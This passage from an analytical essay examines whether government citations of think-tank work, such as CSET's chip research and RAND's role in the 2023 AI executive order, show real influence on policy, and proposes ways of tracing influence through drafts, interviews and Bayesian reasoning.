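Self-citations can be hard to spot in congressional records. Furnas and Wang treated hearings, including witnesses' statements, as congressional documents. A search that did the same could count Dewey Murdick's references to CSET's analysis as Senate citations of CSET. Penn State's rule of excluding testimony prevents this mistake, but it also removes witnesses' citations of other organisations' work. Checking who wrote each statement in the record would be more precise.

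Researchers also have to decide what counts as an organisation's own work. Tran and colleagues generally grouped subsidiaries and programmes with their parent organisation. Under that rule, a comment from CSET would probably count as coming from Georgetown University, and a reference in it to an unrelated Georgetown law professor could count as a self-citation. A narrower rule that counted only CSET's work as its own would avoid this. Under either rule, the White House strategy that highlighted the work of CSET's Ali Crawford, one of the strategy's own reviewers, would not count as a self-citation.

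Even after removing self-citations, Tran and colleagues couldn't have measured the comments' effect on regulation, because many of the dockets hadn't led to a rule. A citation from the agency wouldn't have shown such an effect either, since Alexander Love's 2026 study of federal rules found that agencies often cite comments without changing the rule's binding text.

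## Does a citation show that a decision changed?

### The case for counting

A citation is one of the few traces of a think tank's work that outsiders can check. It appears in a public document under a particular office's name, so a think tank can't easily invent one. A government citation also shows that the report reached someone who writes policy documents, which a download count doesn't.

Officials also seem to cite work relevant to their subject. Mokarrama and Alhoori (2025), in *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents*, used language models to score how closely about 2,300 articles on young people matched the policy documents that cited them. They concluded that most were relevant. This is evidence against the suspicion that officials add citations at random, though a relevant article can still have had no effect on the policy.

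Citations recorded in databases are somewhat less reliable than they look. Yu, Murat and colleagues (2023), in *How can policy document mentions to scholarly papers be interpreted?*, sampled 885 recorded citations from Altmetric, another database that tracks policy documents, and had to discard 29% of them. In about 10% of cases the policy document was no longer available, and in another 10% it wasn't a policy document. In 7% they couldn't find the cited paper in the text. A think tank can avoid most of these problems by linking to each document, as CSET did in its first brochure.

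### Agencies often cite comments without changing the rule

Federal rulemaking is unusually good for testing whether citations accompany changes, because agencies publish both a proposed and a final version of each rule. Between the two, the agency takes public comments, and the preamble to the final rule explains the agency's reasoning and discusses those comments. Researchers can see which comments the agency cited and compare the two versions.

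Love (2026), in *Hearing, not heeding*, studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Love tracked changes in the binding provisions, separately from the preamble, using software that compares the meaning of passages. In roughly two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text in response. Agencies regularly cited comments they ultimately rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

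Love argues that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court. Opponents of a rule can ask a judge to strike it down as arbitrary, and the judge will look at whether the agency considered their objections. An agency can protect itself by citing an objection and explaining why it disagrees, without changing the policy. Well-resourced groups can best afford to sue, which may be why agencies are so careful to cite them.

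Other research supports this explanation. The law requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, argue that court doctrines have encouraged agencies to write far longer preambles. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important rules, found that agencies responded in much more detail to comments on a rule's legal foundation than to other comments, but rarely changed the policy as a result.

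Even when a rule does change after an agency cites a comment, the comment may not be the reason. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, divided proposed rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into individual obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, and checked whether the final rules revised 12,243 of them. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, but it also revised 51.5% of the others. No commenter had addressed most of the revised obligations. Among obligations in the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. A commenter who claimed credit for a revision would therefore often be taking credit for a change the EPA might have made anyway.

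Comments do sometimes seem to influence agencies. The Mercatus Center study found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised, though more often in response to requests for clearer wording than to substantive comments. Tran and colleagues describe a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Think tanks are well placed to write such comments.

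Love's two-thirds figure applies to think tanks' own comments to agencies and shouldn't be applied to citations of their reports in Congress. Agencies have to respond to significant objections, but congressional committees don't have to cite a think tank like CSET, and courts don't overturn a statute because a committee report ignored a critic. Committee staff therefore have little reason to cite a report just to reject it, and probably do so less often than agencies. But they are also free to cite only sources that agree with them.

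### Research used to defend a settled position

Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2023), in *Science communication in Congress*, examined how congressional offices use science. They interviewed 58 staff members who handled energy, natural resources and science in members' personal offices, and surveyed 68 science and engineering fellows who had each spent a year working in Congress. They called the use of science "strategic" if it supported a position the office already held, and "substantive" if it helped the office reach a decision. Strategic use is close to symbolic use, and substantive use to instrumental use.

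Staff used science strategically 73% of the time and substantively 19% of the time, according to Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary of the study for animal advocates. The fellows' figures were 68% and 18%, so the ratio was nearly four to one in both groups. In *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) report that they had expected the fellows to make more substantive use of science, because having a fellow for a year arguably gives an office more capacity to explore issues in depth. Any extra capacity evidently made little difference to how the fellows used science.

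But an office can settle its position before it settles the wording of a bill. Faunalytics reports that between 71% and 88% of staff, depending on the type of use, drew on science to develop or amend legislation. An office that has already decided to subsidise chip factories may still need research to decide which factories should qualify. Some strategic use could change what a law does, so the 73% doesn't measure the share of research that made no difference.

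Staff had more trouble using science when their office had no position. In that situation, 94% said they lacked time, compared with 67% when they were defending an established position. They were also more likely to have trouble finding information or knowing whom to ask. A think tank could probably make the most difference in offices without a position, but those offices account for a small share of the use of science and so perhaps a small share of the citations.

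These figures may not apply to AI policy. Energy and natural resources are highly partisan subjects, which may have raised the share of strategic use, and the researchers collected their data before Congress paid much attention to AI. A letter in *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) draws on the same research and suggests that emerging technologies offer more room for substantive use while the parties haven't yet taken sides.

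Policy documents also tend to cite research to support an argument. Yu and colleagues read the text around each usable citation in their sample and classified the apparent motive. More than 30% of the motives were to support the policy argument by listing relevant work. However, the finished text can't show whether the writers found a paper before or after making up their minds. Yu and colleagues also describe an Australian study that worked backwards from 86 policy documents on childhood obesity. It concluded that the citations weren't enough to show that the research had influenced policy.

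### CSET's research and the chip laws

CSET's work on computer chips is a good test because CSET makes strong claims about it and Congress passed two relevant laws. In its first brochure, CSET says that its chip research was "incorporated" into the CHIPS for America Act, a bill to support American chip manufacturing, and that it made recommendations for the act at Congress's request. In its 2023 report, CSET claims more modestly that its early work "laid part of the groundwork" for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

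CSET published early enough to have had some influence on both laws. Its first papers came out in September 2019, and a brief on America's advantage in AI chips followed that December. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced the CHIPS for America Act in June 2020, and it became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. But CSET's 2023 report links to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, which came out in January 2021, too late to affect the first law. That paper could have influenced the 2022 act, whose chip provisions mainly funded programmes that Congress had already authorised.

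CSET's brochure summarises its main recommendations on chips, which can be compared with the two laws:

| CSET's recommendation | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| Incentives to build chip factories in the US | Authorised grants in the first law and funded them in the second |
| Investment in long-term research | Authorised research programmes in the first law and funded them in the second |
| Export controls coordinated with allies | Created a fund for work with allies on secure supply chains, but imposed no new controls on exports to China |
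| Development of a skilled workforce | Funded training, but left out a House proposal to make it easier for foreign scientists with doctorates to stay |

The recommendations that match the bill most closely are also the least specific to CSET. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, also wanted manufacturing incentives and research funding. It supported the bill when the senators introduced it, and its members stood to receive the grants. A month before the bill was introduced, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had announced plans for a factory in Arizona, with the Trump administration's support. In 2021, a global chip shortage forced carmakers to halt production, which gave Congress another reason to spend the money. Congress would probably have subsidised chip factories without any research from CSET.

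CSET's influence is more plausible in the details. Its emphasis on allies was less common than the call for subsidies, and the fund for work with allies is the best place to look for an effect. But the bill that Cornyn and Warner introduced in June 2020 already included the fund, so CSET would have had to persuade the drafters before then. The December 2019 brief was early enough, and private advice might have been too. Earlier drafts or the drafters' recollections could show whether either made a difference.

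A citation search would instead turn up the June 2021 White House report, which cited CSET's semiconductor workforce research and urged Congress to spend at least $50 billion on chips. Congress did so the following year. A think tank could easily claim that the citation led to the law, even though the White House cited CSET about workers. CSET's research stressed how much the industry depends on foreign talent. The House proposal on foreign scientists was the measure closest to that research, and Congress left it out of the final act.

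### RAND and the AI executive order

In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October. Its sources were an AI researcher who knew about the drafting and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Politico said the provisions RAND had advanced included reporting requirements for the most powerful AI systems. It also reported that Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, favoured similar policies and had given RAND more than $15 million that year. RAND did not dispute that its experts had advised on the order, and said its purpose was to share its research and expertise with policymakers.

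The order doesn't mention RAND, so a search of its text would miss this involvement. If Politico's account is right, RAND had a much more direct role in this decision than a think tank whose report appears in a footnote.

Even involvement in drafting doesn't prove that a think tank changed the decision. The White House had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023, and other experts were calling for companies to report on their most powerful models. Without RAND, officials might have written a similar requirement or a weaker one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which limits the effect of any influence RAND had on it.

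### Briefings and staff who join the government

Much of a think tank's contact with policymakers takes place in private, and a briefing usually leaves nothing for an official to cite. CSET gave its 200th briefing in May 2020, four months before it published its 50th piece of analysis, so it had given at least four briefings for every publication.

Think tank staff can also work inside the offices that make decisions. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, lists temporary fellows and detailees (staff on loan from another organisation) among the sources of technical advice for Congress. Through CSET's congressional fellowship programme, Tina Huang, a research analyst, worked for a member of Congress with a leading role on AI. She said in CSET's brochure that it was "amazing to see legislation emerge from my work", though the brochure doesn't name the legislation. If she helped to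 write a bill, she didn't need to cite CSET in it.

These moves make it hard to say which organisation deserves the credit. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, left for a White House post in 2021 and took over RAND in 2022, the year before it advised on the executive order. His ideas about AI policy could have reached the White House through his own work there, CSET's reports, or RAND. CSET and RAND could each truthfully describe him as part of their influence, so adding their claims together would count him twice.

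Hiring can also make a think tank look more influential than it is. A government that already wants tighter chip controls will tend to recruit people who favour them. The new official may then carry out a policy that the government would have adopted anyway.

### How to look for influence directly

Researchers can better estimate what would have happened without a report by comparing drafts. They would list the report's specific recommendations, find the first draft in which each one appears, and check whether that draft came before or after the report reached the drafters. They would also need to know how often drafts change anyway. In the EPA study, the agency revised about half of even the obligations that drew little or no comment.

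Fan and Yao used a computer to measure how similar old and new drafts were, then had people check a sample without seeing the computer's labels. They found that text similarity couldn't reliably separate editorial changes from substantive ones. Replacing "may" with "must" barely alters a sentence but can create a legal duty. People therefore still need to read the passages that matter most.

Interviews can fill in what the drafts leave out. An interviewer should ask where a provision came from before naming any think tank. An official who mentions CSET unprompted provides better evidence than one who agrees, when asked, that CSET was helpful. Interviewing people who opposed the provision, or who worked for other organisations that supported it, would help check the official's account.

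Researchers can then compare the think tank's explanation with its rivals, such as industry lobbying or a decision that officials had already made. A piece of evidence is useful to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the report mattered) ÷ P(evidence if it didn't)

Suppose a researcher starts with a 10% chance that a report changed a provision, which is odds of 1 to 9. The researcher then considers two possible pieces of evidence, with invented probabilities:

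| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the report mattered | Chance if it didn't | New chance that the report mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A committee cited the report | 60% | 40% | 14% |
| The report's unusual wording entered the draft just after a briefing | 30% | 1% | 77% |

The citation hardly changes the estimated chance that the report changed the decision, because committees often cite reports that made no difference. Finding no citation would only lower that chance from 10% to about 7%. The unusual wording is much stronger evidence because it would rarely appear by coincidence.

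Defenders of citation counts can fairly reply that such investigations are slow and often impossible. A database search takes minutes, whereas tracing one provision can take weeks of reading and interviews, and Congress rarely releases early drafts. Officials forget where they first heard an idea, especially years later. Many also have a stake in who gets the credit. A senator may want to claim an idea as their own, and a former CSET employee may want to credit CSET. Even the recording behind the RAND story came from an internal meeting, where speakers might have had reasons to emphasise RAND's importance to their colleagues.

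These problems make it unrealistic to trace every report, but a think tank could trace a small sample. If it published 50 reports in a year, it could choose five at random at the end of that year and pay an outside researcher to investigate them two years later. Choosing at random would prevent the think tank from picking only its successes, and the sample could include reports that nobody cited.
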